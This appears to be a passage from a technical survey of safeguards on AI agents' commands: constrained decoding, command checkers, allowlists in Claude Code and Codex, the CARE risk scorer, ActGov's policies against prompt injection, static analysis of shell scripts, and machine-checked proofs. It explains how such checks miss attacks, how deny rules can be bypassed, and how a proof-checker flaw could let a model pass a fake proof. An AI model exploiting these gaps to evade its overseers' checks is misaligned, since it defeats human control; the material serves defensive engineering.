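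Özgü and colleagues estimate c(t) with a small separate model instead. They train it on 1,000 unconstrained responses per grammar, giving it the states of the parser and the lexer and the candidate token. On 14 grammars for short formulas, the resulting distribution was on average four to five times closer to the correct one than with masking, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. Generation took at most 25% longer than with plain masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The results were less consistent on four database queries, and plain masking was best on one of them. Because the method only reweights tokens that the mask permits, every finished output still fits the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask on.

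Even a perfect correction can't restore an option that the grammar leaves out. Suppose a model given a vague request would ask the user a question in 99% of runs and delete files in the other 1%. If the grammar allows only the deletion, the model will delete files every time, whether the system uses masking or the exact formula.

A grammar can't express some properties, such as whether a text is insulting. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, use a classifier to define the property. For each likely next token, their method drafts a continuation and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the property, then raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. In tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, the outputs had the desired property more than 95% of the time.

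The estimates are approximate, so the method makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. If an agent runs 200 commands a day, a 5% failure rate would mean ten daily violations. Like BEAVER's toxicity oracle, the classifier can also be wrong.

### Constraints on types and meaning

The usual kind of grammar can't express rules that depend on earlier parts of a program, such as whether a variable exists or what type of value it holds. Mündler and colleagues tested models on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and found that 94% of the compilation errors in the generated code were type errors, which break rules of this kind. Only 6% were syntax errors.

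"Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models" describes a decoder that tracks the type of every variable and allows a token only if the program can still be completed without type errors. In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires a string. Closing the bracket here would be valid syntax but cause a type error. The decoder searches for operations that turn a number into a string, finds `.toString()` and allows it. On models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the method cut compilation errors by more than half when the models wrote or translated code. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms.

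A later study, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026), tested the same decoder on six models and found the opposite effect on working code. In nearly every setting, the models passed more tests without the decoder. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, solved 82.3% of one set of problems without it and 72.3% with it. The study ran each setting ten times and counted any run that exceeded 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens as a failure.

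Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the decoder, which rejects some valid programs. One model started to call a function, `isPalindrome`, before defining it. TypeScript allows this but the decoder doesn't, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that begins with the same letters, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers. Without the decoder, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the decoder would have rejected 982 of them.

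The same paper also tests a complete grammar for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, to separate the effect of gaps in a grammar from the effect of constraints in general. The complete grammar raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for a model with 2 billion parameters, while a model with 80 billion scored 62.5% with or without it. Forbidding the optional space before an equals sign reduced the larger model's score to 1.9%, mostly because the model ran out of time. A similarly small gap in a command grammar could severely impair a capable agent, so developers need to test grammars on the model that will use them.

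Other decoders enforce rules about what a program computes. One example in *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the decoder blocks "+" because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It permits another "2" because the model could still write "1+221". Deciding whether a valid completion exists is impossible in general, even when checking a finished program is easy, so ChopChop relies on approximations that the developer supplies for each rule.

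*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to C programs and uses automated solvers to rule out certain errors, such as division by zero. If the model writes `16 / num`, for example, the decoder accepts it only if the earlier code guarantees that `num` isn't zero. This comes closer to guaranteeing safety than a grammar does, but a program without these errors can still do harm, such as deleting the wrong directory.

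Solvers sometimes can't reach an answer. AGDecode can then reject the token, which keeps the guarantee but may block good code. It can also let the model continue and decide after more of the program has been written, but then the harness must not run the program until the solver has confirmed that it is safe.

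## Checking a proposed command against rules

A harness can let the model write freely and check the finished command against rules before running it. This check needs only the command's text, so it works with any hosted model, whereas constrained decoding works inside the system that generates the text.

### Syntax, program names and options

The simplest checks find out whether a command could run at all. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, describes a checker with three tests:

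1. It runs `bash -n`, which makes Bash parse the command without executing it.
2. It looks up the program to see whether it exists on the machine.
3. It compares each option with a list taken from the program's help text and manual page. If it can't extract a list, it skips this test.

The checker takes about 2.6 milliseconds per command once it has stored the lists. Althoubi tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples written by people. The rest had deliberate errors, split equally among nonexistent programs, malformed syntax, invented long options (with two dashes) and invented short options.

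| Tests used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three, long options only | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms in the full version came from real options that the checker had failed to find in the help text. The last version abstains on options with one dash and several letters, because these may be several one-letter options run together. This removed 59 of the false alarms without lowering recall, but the benchmark contained no invented options of that form, so it could not have shown a drop in recall.

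Many invalid commands would fail harmlessly without a checker. Some would not, for example:

```
archive-logs /srv/app/logs; find /srv/app/logs -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
```

Suppose a model proposes a line that runs `archive-logs` and then, after a semicolon, a command that deletes the files. If the machine has no program called `archive-logs`, the shell reports an error and deletes the files anyway, because it runs the command after a semicolon even when the one before it fails. A checker that looks up both programs first would refuse the whole line.

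The recall figures are based on artificial errors. Althoubi tested only 42 commands from a real model, and all were valid, so this test can't show how many of a real model's mistakes the checker would catch.

### Why both `find` commands pass

Both versions of the log-file command pass all three tests. Bash can parse them, `find` exists, and `-name`, `-mtime` and `-delete` are real options. Since the two commands contain the same words, a checker that looks up each option separately must give the same result for both. The abstaining version of the checker doesn't look these options up, because each has one dash and several letters. Althoubi designed the checker to judge whether a command can run as written, and leaves it to other safeguards to judge whether its effect is right.

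A developer could add a rule for `find` that `-delete` must be the last word and must follow at least one test. That would stop the faulty variant, but not this command:

```
find /srv/app/logs -name '*.log' -o -mtime +30 -delete
```

Here `-o` means "or". When the name test succeeds, `find` skips the rest of the expression, so it keeps every `.log` file and deletes other files that are more than 30 days old. Of the three files in the earlier example, it would delete only `index.db`, the one that isn't a log. To catch this, a checker needs program analysis to work out what the whole expression does.

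### How many alarms are right

In Althoubi's benchmark, 98.2% of the abstaining checker's alarms were right. That figure is high because four out of five commands in the benchmark were invalid. Suppose a share q of commands is bad, and the checker has recall r and false-positive rate f. Then

share of alarms that are right = qr / (qr + (1 − q)f)

With r = 0.958, f = 0.07 and q = 0.01, the result is 0.00958/0.07888, or about 12%. The same checker gives very different results as q changes:

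| Bad commands | Caught per 10,000 commands | False alarms per 10,000 commands | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the benchmark) | 7,664 | 140 | 98% |
| 10% | 958 | 630 | 60% |
| 1% | 96 | 693 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 699 | 1.4% |

If 100 of 10,000 commands are bad and the errors are of the same kinds as in the benchmark, the syntax and program tests catch 50 of the bad commands with no false alarms. The option test catches another 46 but raises 693 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms are correct.

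Althoubi therefore recommends that the syntax and program tests block commands and that the option test only warn. A real harness would need to handle exceptions to the zero false-positive rate, because the program lookup doesn't recognize aliases or functions that a user has defined in the shell. The option warning can go to the agent, which can look up the option and try again, so a false alarm adds one step. An agent that runs 200 commands a day would get about 14 false warnings, and a person who had to read them all might reasonably stop paying attention.

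### Edits to files

Agents also change files through editing tools, and how an edit identifies its target determines whether a program can catch a mistake. Suppose an agent submits an edit to replace lines 40 to 52, but another program has added a line near the top of the file since the agent read it. The edit overwrites the wrong lines without causing an error. If the agent had quoted the text to be replaced, the tool could have found that text in its new position or reported it missing.

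Althoubi measured how often edits change the wrong place, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. When the code had shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text never changed the wrong place, and neither did diffs, which include some of the surrounding lines. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even when nothing had moved, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

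When Althoubi changed the indentation or moved lines, only 17.6% of edits that required an exact quotation went through. Approximate matching raised this to 97.7%, but the other 2.3% silently changed the wrong place, and the silent error rate rose to 39% for edits with several parts. A stricter tool that required one clearly best match made a single silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the single edits affected by such changes and rejected the rest. That tradeoff suits most agents, because an agent can read the file again after a rejected edit but may never notice an edit made in the wrong place.

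Althoubi concludes that if a request identifies its target only by an opaque code, a checker has nothing to compare with the task, and the interface needs to change. In the PocketOS deletion, a checker could have compared the database's name with the task if Railway's API had required that name as well as the volume identifier.

### Allowlists and denylists

Most harnesses decide whether to run a command by checking it against a list. An allowlist names the commands that may run without the user's approval, and a denylist names those that may not run. If an allowlist omits a harmless command, the user is asked unnecessarily, but if a denylist omits a harmful one, the command may run. Denylists tend to have large gaps. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 22 patterns for destructive commands and data theft. The list raised no false alarms on 329 safe commands, but caught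 only 17% of 220 dangerous ones.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has deny rules, allow rules, and ask rules for commands that need approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. A user who denies all commands for a cloud service therefore can't make an exception with a narrower allow rule. When a line contains several commands, each needs permission.

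Claude Code treats `find` as a read-only command and normally runs searches without asking. In manual mode, however, `find` with `-delete` requires approval even if the user has allowed `find` in general. The user can usually exempt a specific deletion by writing the full command as a rule, but this doesn't work for a command that contains `*.log`, because an asterisk in a rule stands for any text. Unless the developer adds a custom check, Claude Code will show the same kind of approval request for the correct log-file command and the faulty variant every time, so the user has to spot the difference.

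OpenAI's *Rules* describes the lists that decide which commands Codex can run outside its sandbox. A rule matches the first few words of a command and allows it, forbids it or requires approval. If several rules match, the strictest applies. This makes it possible to tell the two log-file commands apart:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["find", "/srv/app/logs", "-delete"],
    decision = "forbidden",
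)
```

The rule matches the faulty variant, whose third word is `-delete`, but not the correct command, whose third word is `-name`. However, the rule covers only this directory, and someone has to anticipate the mistake to write it. A developer can list examples that a rule should and should not match, and Codex tests them when it loads the file.

Codex splits simple chains of commands and checks each part separately, so permission for `git add` doesn't extend to a deletion later on the same line. It treats a script with more complicated features, such as substitutions, as a single call and doesn't try to interpret its contents.

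An approval can also cover more than the user intended. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode uses a table of about 130 entries to determine how much of a command an "always allow" answer covers. A user who gives that answer for one `git commit` permits later commits but not every `git` command. OpenCode has no list of dangerous commands.

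Allowlists work best for commands that only read. In an account of how its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) gives the examples of viewing proposed code changes and inspecting the state of running services, which the agent can do outside the sandbox without approval. Rules about a command's arguments are harder to get right. Anthropic calls them "fragile" and says that a deny rule is not a security boundary, because it matches the text of a command and there is often more than one way to start the same program. Liu and colleagues note that command filters in deployed agents have misjudged commands.

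### Scoring commands with CARE

CARE, published in July 2026, combines several kinds of evidence about a command. It sees the command and some information about the file system, but not the user's request. It works in five stages:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, for example by simplifying the quoting and extracting a command that has been wrapped inside another one. It executes nothing.
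2. It parses the result into programs, arguments and connections between them, and gives the structure a score from 0 to 1. An ordinary pipe scores 0.05, and a pipe that feeds text to an interpreter scores 1.
3. It scores the type of command, the paths and any known dangerous patterns. Listing files scores 0 for type, copying them 0.15 and downloading 0.40. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10 for path and writing to it 0.70. The patterns come from 139 rules, most of them based on public catalogues of attack techniques.
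4. It adds the scores, with a weight of 0.3 each for type, path and pattern and 0.1 for structure. A total below 0.15 lets the command run, and 0.35 or more blocks it.
5. If the total is in between, it blocks the command when one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected path. Otherwise it asks a language model, with instructions to refuse when in doubt.

In one example, an `rsync` command that copies files to another server scores 0.40 for type, 0.75 for pattern and zero on everything else, so its total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345. This is just below the blocking threshold, so the model lets the command run.

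On the main test, CARE blocked 167 of 220 dangerous commands (75.9% recall) and 3 of 329 safe ones (a 0.91% false-positive rate), taking 2.32 milliseconds on average. The headline result is an F1 score of 85.64%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of blocked commands that were dangerous, and can hide that about a quarter of the dangerous commands got through. Of the 549 commands, 23 reached the model. The model released three, all harmless file copies, and kept the other 20 blocked.

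In the version without the model, lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised recall from 76% to 97% but also raised the false-positive rate from 1.8% to 23%.

The false-positive rate was higher on three other samples of safe commands, between 8% and 13%, partly because the researchers had included harmless commands that look dangerous. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of commands are dangerous, then in every 10,000 commands CARE will catch 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 safe ones. At a false-positive rate of 8%, it would wrongly block about 790.

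#### What the sandbox test counted

Liu and colleagues also had a model write 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and ran them in a sandbox. They counted a command as "realised harm" if the guard let it through and it ran successfully.

| Guard | Commands that passed and ran | Share of all 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 449 | 74.83% |
| CARE without the model | 224 | 37.33% |
| Full CARE | 315 | 52.50% |

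The 37.33% in the abstract of *CARE* is for the version without the model. That version stopped half of the commands that would otherwise have run, while full CARE stopped 30%. The model released commands that the fixed rules had blocked, possibly because the same model had written them. The test didn't measure damage, so it counted a command that ran successfully but achieved little the same as a disastrous one.

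The model makes CARE less of a nuisance in ordinary work, but a developer who expects attacks is better off using CARE without it.

CARE would probably not prevent the log-file mistake. Its published tables classify `find` as read-only with a type score of 0, and the only special case they list for it is starting a shell. Unless one of the 139 patterns covers `-delete`, both commands would score close to zero and run. CARE also checks each command separately, so it can miss harmful sequences.

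### Policies for typed tool calls

A shell command packs the program, its options and its targets into one string, and a checker has to work out which is which. A typed tool call has a separate, named field for each argument. The log-file request could become:

```
delete_old_files(directory="/srv/app/logs", ending=".log", min_age_days=30)
```

With a typed tool, a rule can require that `directory` is on a list and `min_age_days` is at least 30, without interpreting any shell syntax. The order of the arguments doesn't matter because the tool's own code contains the correct `find` command. In Claude Code, a deny rule can match a named field of a typed tool, but it can't match the shell tool's command field this way, because one string can contain several commands.

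Typed calls also make it practical to write rules about where an argument came from. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. It converts each tool call and its context into a fixed set of records with a few possible values each, including whether the task permits the tool and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The policy then limits each task to the tools it needs, imposes general prohibitions, such as a ban on following instructions in untrusted content to send data, and requires extra steps when the situation is unclear.

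A language model drafts the rules before deployment, and an automated solver called Z3 looks for gaps. For a safety requirement A, it searches for records r and a decision v such that

P(r, v) and not A(r, v)

where P(r, v) means that the policy gives decision v for those records. If the solver finds such a case, the model revises the rules. If it proves that none exists, the policy meets the requirement for every possible combination of records. An administrator reviews the rules, and ordinary code then applies them to each call.

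The proof covers only the rules. During use, a language model still fills in the records that require understanding text. If the model labels an attacker's address as one the user supplied, the rules may approve the call even though they contain no logical errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on AgentDyn and AgentDojo, two collections of simulated office and personal tasks. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but with about 315 attacks per model, the true success rate on similar attacks could be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. Real attackers could succeed more often because they can adapt to the rules.

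Some models completed fewer tasks with ActGov. With no attack under way, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60% of the AgentDyn tasks with ActGov and 77% without it, though Qwen3.6-flash completed 67% either way. Rules developed on one collection of tasks were far too strict for the other. DeepSeek completed only 10% of the AgentDyn tasks under the rules developed on AgentDojo, so a company would need to develop rules on its own tools and tasks.

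A policy for typed calls also assumes that each tool does what its description says. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, address this problem. The researchers, at Brown University, give the example of a tool that claims to write a file but also sends usage data over the network. Their system analyses the tool's code in advance and produces a summary of its effects, which they call a synopsis:

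```
input(path) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

The last line shows that information about the file's content can reach the network. If the policy forbids this for sensitive code, the harness refuses the call before the tool starts. The synopsis can't show which file the tool will write to, because that depends on the call, so the tool's developer has to wrap the write in a small sandbox that receives the policy for each call and checks the path. The analysis confirms that the developer has done so.

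Adam and colleagues tested this on three scenarios, each with one version the policy should allow and one it should block. The combined system made the right decision in all six cases. The analysis alone got five right and wrongly blocked a legitimate write, while a single fixed sandbox around all the tools got three right. Six cases are only enough to show that the idea can work, and the experiment assumed that a correct policy already existed for each one.

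The analysis covers tools written in Rust. If a tool starts a shell, its effects depend on a command the analysis can't interpret, so the analysis has to assume the worst or rely on the sandbox. Adam and colleagues suggest adding a separate analysis of the shell commands.

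## Predicting a program's effects by analysis and proof

The two `find` commands consist of the same valid words, so a checker can reliably tell them apart only by working out what each would do. Static analysis tries to do this from a program's text, without running it. Sometimes it can prove that the program will behave as required, and the proof holds however unlikely the model was to write that program.

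### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose someone built an analyser that could always tell whether a script would delete the directory `/srv/audit`. Anyone could then give it the following script, where `search` is a program that never touches that directory:

```
./search; rm -r /srv/audit
```

The shell runs `rm` only after `search` finishes. If `search` runs forever, `rm` never deletes the directory, so the analyser's answer would also show whether `search` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program, so no such analyser can exist.

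Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of the text, such as whether a script contains `-delete`. It also doesn't rule out answering the question for a particular program, and the answer is easy for many commands, such as `ls`, which deletes nothing.

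An analyser for a general-purpose language therefore has to miss some faults, raise some false alarms or leave some cases undecided. A sound analyser can't miss faults, so it will always reject some harmless programs or fail to decide them. Avoiding all three problems requires restricting programs to a language simple enough to analyse completely.

### Why shell scripts are especially hard

Shell scripts cause more trouble than most programs. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou et al., 2026) traces much of it to expansion, in which the shell rewrites each line before running it. The shell replaces variables with their values, replaces `*` with matching filenames and splits the result at spaces. If the variable `X` holds `my path/`, then `rm $X` tries to delete `my` and `path/` separately. An iTunes updater that wiped users' drives in 2001 contained code vulnerable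 to this splitting.

A shell script also does most of its work by running separate programs such as `rm` and `find`. Even a perfect analyser of the shell language has no information about what these programs do, and they may be written in any language or supplied without source code.

A program's effects also depend on the machine's state. The command `cd logs` works only if there is a directory called `logs`. If there isn't, the shell usually prints an error and runs the next line in the wrong directory.

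### The Steam updater bug

In 2015, the Linux updater for Steam, Valve's games platform, deleted some users' files because of two lines that were far apart in the script:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# 342 more lines
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is supposed to find the directory that contains the script. `$0` holds the path the user typed to start the script, and `${0%/*}` cuts off the last slash and everything after it. For `/opt/steam/update.sh`, this leaves `/opt/steam`. The script changes to that directory, prints its name and stores the name in `STEAMROOT`. The last line then deletes everything in `/opt/steam` to make room for the new version.

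If the script is run as plain `update.sh`, there is no slash to cut at, so the script tries to change to a directory called `update.sh`. This fails because `update.sh` is a file. The `&&` runs `echo` only if `cd` succeeds, so `STEAMROOT` is empty. The last line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on the machine that the user has permission to delete.

Lazarek and colleagues built an analyser called SaSh that finds this bug by symbolic execution, a form of static analysis that follows a program's paths with unknowns in place of concrete values. It works as follows:

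1. SaSh treats the value of `${0%/*}` as an unknown string.
2. At `cd`, it splits the analysis in two, because `&&` makes the next step depend on whether `cd` succeeds.
3. On the path where `cd` succeeds, `STEAMROOT` equals the new directory. On the other path, it is empty.
4. At `rm`, SaSh looks up a short description of the command, which states that `rm` deletes every path in its arguments.
5. It checks whether any of these paths is on a list of critical ones. The solver Z3 confirms that on the failure path they include everything under `/`, and SaSh reports the line and the empty variable.

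Tracing the script from the first line to the last is difficult because 83 explicit branching points lie in between. If each could go either way independently, there would be about 10<sup>25</sup> paths. SaSh therefore begins with a quick pass that follows only one side of each branch, the one with more potentially destructive commands. It found the bug in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds.

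### How well SaSh did

Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs and used them to compare SaSh with ShellCheck, the most widely used linter for shell scripts. A linter searches a program's text for patterns that often indicate mistakes. The researchers credited ShellCheck with finding a bug if it gave any related warning. They also rewrote 19 of the scripts to look different but behave the same.

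| | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found, out of 116 | 115 | 42 |
| Bugs found in the rewritten scripts, out of 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Warnings that remained after the bug was fixed | 0 | 7 |

SaSh found 97 of the 115 bugs within one second and the rest within a minute, so it is fast enough to run before many of an agent's commands.

ShellCheck's developers added a rule for the Steam bug after the disaster, but moving the slash from the `rm` line to the end of the first line avoids the warning. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, give two attempted fixes that differ by one character. One deletes files only if the path is not the root directory, and the other only if it is. ShellCheck doesn't detect that the first is safe or that the second is always wrong.

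SaSh's score of 115 out of 116 probably overstates how well it works, because Lazarek and colleagues tested it on the same scripts from which they derived the eight classes of misbehaviour it looks for. Better evidence comes from open-source projects, where SaSh found 70 new bugs in 44 projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes. The researchers checked each bug by hand, and maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes when the paper was written. However, the count of confirmed bugs doesn't show how many other warnings were wrong. Also, people wrote the 61 test scripts, so the results may not apply to commands that agents write.

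SaSh missed only one bug, because whether the script's behavior was wrong depended on what the user wanted. With the option `--print-debs`, a Debian installation script prints a list of packages and then deletes the directory the user named. Other scripts delete such directories on purpose, so SaSh doesn't treat this as a mistake unless someone configures it to.

### Why silence doesn't prove safety

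Almost any script could do damage on some machine, so an analyser that reported every possibility would flag most uses of `rm`. SaSh avoids this by making optimistic assumptions. It assumes each command either succeeds completely or fails completely, and it considers failure only where the script explicitly depends on the result. It normally follows a loop for three iterations. If it has no description of a command, it assumes the command has no effects.

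These assumptions reduce false alarms, but they also mean that SaSh is not sound. Suppose an agent proposes to run `archive-logs`, a company's own program that deletes each log after copying it. Without a description of `archive-logs`, SaSh would report nothing.

One repaired version of the Steam updater can still delete everything, as the original did. It runs `rm` only if `STEAMROOT` isn't empty, but if someone puts the script in the root directory and starts it there as `./update.sh`, `cd` succeeds and `STEAMROOT` becomes `/`. Lazarek and colleagues describe this fix as safe in every environment, and SaSh no longer warns about deleting the root. Another fix, by Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, does prevent the deletion, because it resolves the path first and refuses to continue if the result is `/`.

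A warning from SaSh is a good reason for an agent's harness to stop a command, but the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that the command is safe.

### What an analyser would need to know about `find`

SaSh's description of `rm` is short because the order of the options hardly matters. `rm -r -f` and `rm -f -r` delete the same things. The arguments of `find` are more like a small program. An analyser would need a description of which words are tests and which are actions, the left-to-right rules by which `find` combines them, and which words, such as `-help`, affect the whole command wherever they appear.

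With this knowledge, an analyser can work out the condition under which `find` reaches `-delete` for a given file. Let N mean that the name ends in `.log` and M mean that the file passes `-mtime +30`. The analyser then uses a solver to check whether anything could satisfy the deletion condition without being an old log file.

| Command | Deletes if | Wrong deletion that the solver could find |
|---|---|---|
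| `-name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | N and M | an old, empty directory called `backup.log` |
| `-delete -name '*.log' -mtime +30` | always | `today.log` |
| `-name '*.log' -o -mtime +30 -delete` | not N, and M | `index.db` |

The solver finds a small fault even in the correct command, which doesn't check that it is deleting a file rather than a directory. Adding `-type f` before `-delete` fixes this. The solver could then prove that the command deletes only old log files, whatever `/srv/app/logs` contains. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because `find` expressions made only of such tests and `-delete` form a restricted language without loops or calls to other programs.

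This analysis requires someone to state which files the command may delete. An analyser could also catch the faulty variant without knowing what the user wants, by warning about tests that have no effect, which people rarely write. In that variant, the two tests come after `-delete` and no other action follows them, so their results change nothing. The warning wouldn't catch the version with `-o`, in which both tests have an effect.

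This kind of analysis needs descriptions of `find` and thousands of other commands. SaSh comes with a small hand-written library of them. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues propose automating the writing of these descriptions by having a language model extract a command's valid forms from its manual page. A program would then run these forms in test environments and record what each one changes. For `find`, the program would have to vary both the options and the order of the words.

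### Proof-carrying code

The analyser doesn't have to do all the work itself. In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula described proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that the program is safe. For an agent, the procedure might look like this:

1. The operator of the harness writes down a safety policy.
2. The model writes a script, together with a proof that the script obeys the policy.
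3. The harness works out, from the script and the policy, the exact statement that the proof has to establish.
4. A small program called a proof checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule.
5. If the proof is valid and establishes that statement, the harness runs the script. Otherwise it refuses.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof, so it works even if the model is random, careless or hostile. If someone alters the script afterwards, the harness derives a new statement to be proved, and the old proof will normally fail. If the old proof still passes, the altered script also obeys the policy.

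A model can also retry a failed proof without weakening the guarantee. If one attempt in 50 gives a valid proof, the model needs 50 attempts on average, and the failures only take time. Repeated attempts are dangerous with an imperfect filter. If a filter has 90% recall and a model makes seven independent attempts at a harmful command, the chance that at least one gets through is 52%. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof they produce.

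All this assumes that the checker works. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) described a flaw in Lean, a widely used language for writing and checking proofs. Lean had two ways of evaluating a piece of text, and for one example they gave contradictory answers about whether the text was empty. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the researchers could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later. Such flaws matter more when a model writes the proof, because it can make thousands of attempts and one of them may succeed by exploiting the flaw.

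### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

For decades, the main obstacle to proving programs correct was the amount of work it took. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives two examples. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of programs, took about three person-years. The operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

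Language models have greatly reduced the effort that formal proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs (fuzzing). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

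Claude took 239 existing fuzz tests and turned each into a statement that, for every possible input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without crashing, making a memory error or failing an assertion (a condition that the programmers wrote into the code). Fuzzing could never cover all these inputs, since their number has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq verified them. When Claude found a bug, it patched the code and proved the patched version. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, one bug appeared only with an image of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

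The proofs total 180 million lines according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and a billion according to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Either amount is too much for anyone to read, but no one has to, because Rocq checks the proofs.

The guarantees for the 123 verified libraries apply only to the parts of each library that the 239 tests reach. The proofs describe single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, so they don't cover the same library on a laptop with a different processor. They also assume a simplified model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. They do cover the compiled machine code, so they would reveal a compiler bug that introduced a crash into these test programs.

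Other projects in 2026 also suggest that automated tools can reduce the human work needed for verification. Inc. Russia reports that a research tool verified the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar task had taken three specialists five months. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes 1,276 machine-checked translations from Rocq to Lean, and estimates that the verification alone would have taken 2.5 person-years if done entirely by hand.

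Writing code and proving it correct in a single attempt was still difficult in early 2026. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* gave successive models the same 20 programming tasks in Lean. Up to April 2026, the share of solutions that passed ordinary tests was 75 to 95 percentage points higher than the share with a valid proof. Yao observed in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) that verified code was still too expensive for most production use. The October project shows that this is changing quickly, although its proofs concern crashes, which are easier to define than correct results.

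### What a proof leaves to the specification

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what the program must do. If Claude proved that `find` never crashes, the faulty log-file command would still satisfy that specification, because it deletes every file and exits normally.

In the late 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, discussing it and using it, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs that programs require. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits their argument now that language models have made verification popular. Proof checkers have largely solved the problem of dull proofs, since people no longer need to read the proofs themselves. But a checker can't verify that the specification is the one people wanted.

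Specifications can look complete and still leave a lot out. *Who watches the watchers* quotes a theorem guaranteeing that a verified compression library can compress any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompress it to recover the original. But a program that left files unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, and the theorem doesn't cover damaged files or files from other programs.

A proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the program. After a bug turned up in SP1, a formally verified system for proving that a computation ran correctly, the Ethereum Foundation listed the assumptions behind the verification, including that memory was consistent and that certain lookup tables were correct. Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis, a software testing company, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further faults in the verified code with its own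 tests.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that finding bugs by proof depends heavily on knowing which rule to check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs with 21 known logic bugs, in which the code breaks a rule it should follow. In one method, the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct. It found eight of the bugs when it had to work out the rules from the source code, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule.

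Supporters of verification reply that a specification is usually much shorter than the program and its proof, so people can concentrate on reading it carefully. For example, language models wrote most of the proofs for *libshrincs* (2026), a proposed digital signature program for Bitcoin, and people review the definitions and assumptions.

Some specifications already exist in another form. Claude derived its 239 specifications from tests that developers had written. Theorem generated the specifications for its translations automatically, because a translation is correct if it means the same as the original. This works for translations but not for a request to delete old log files, which has no original to compare with.

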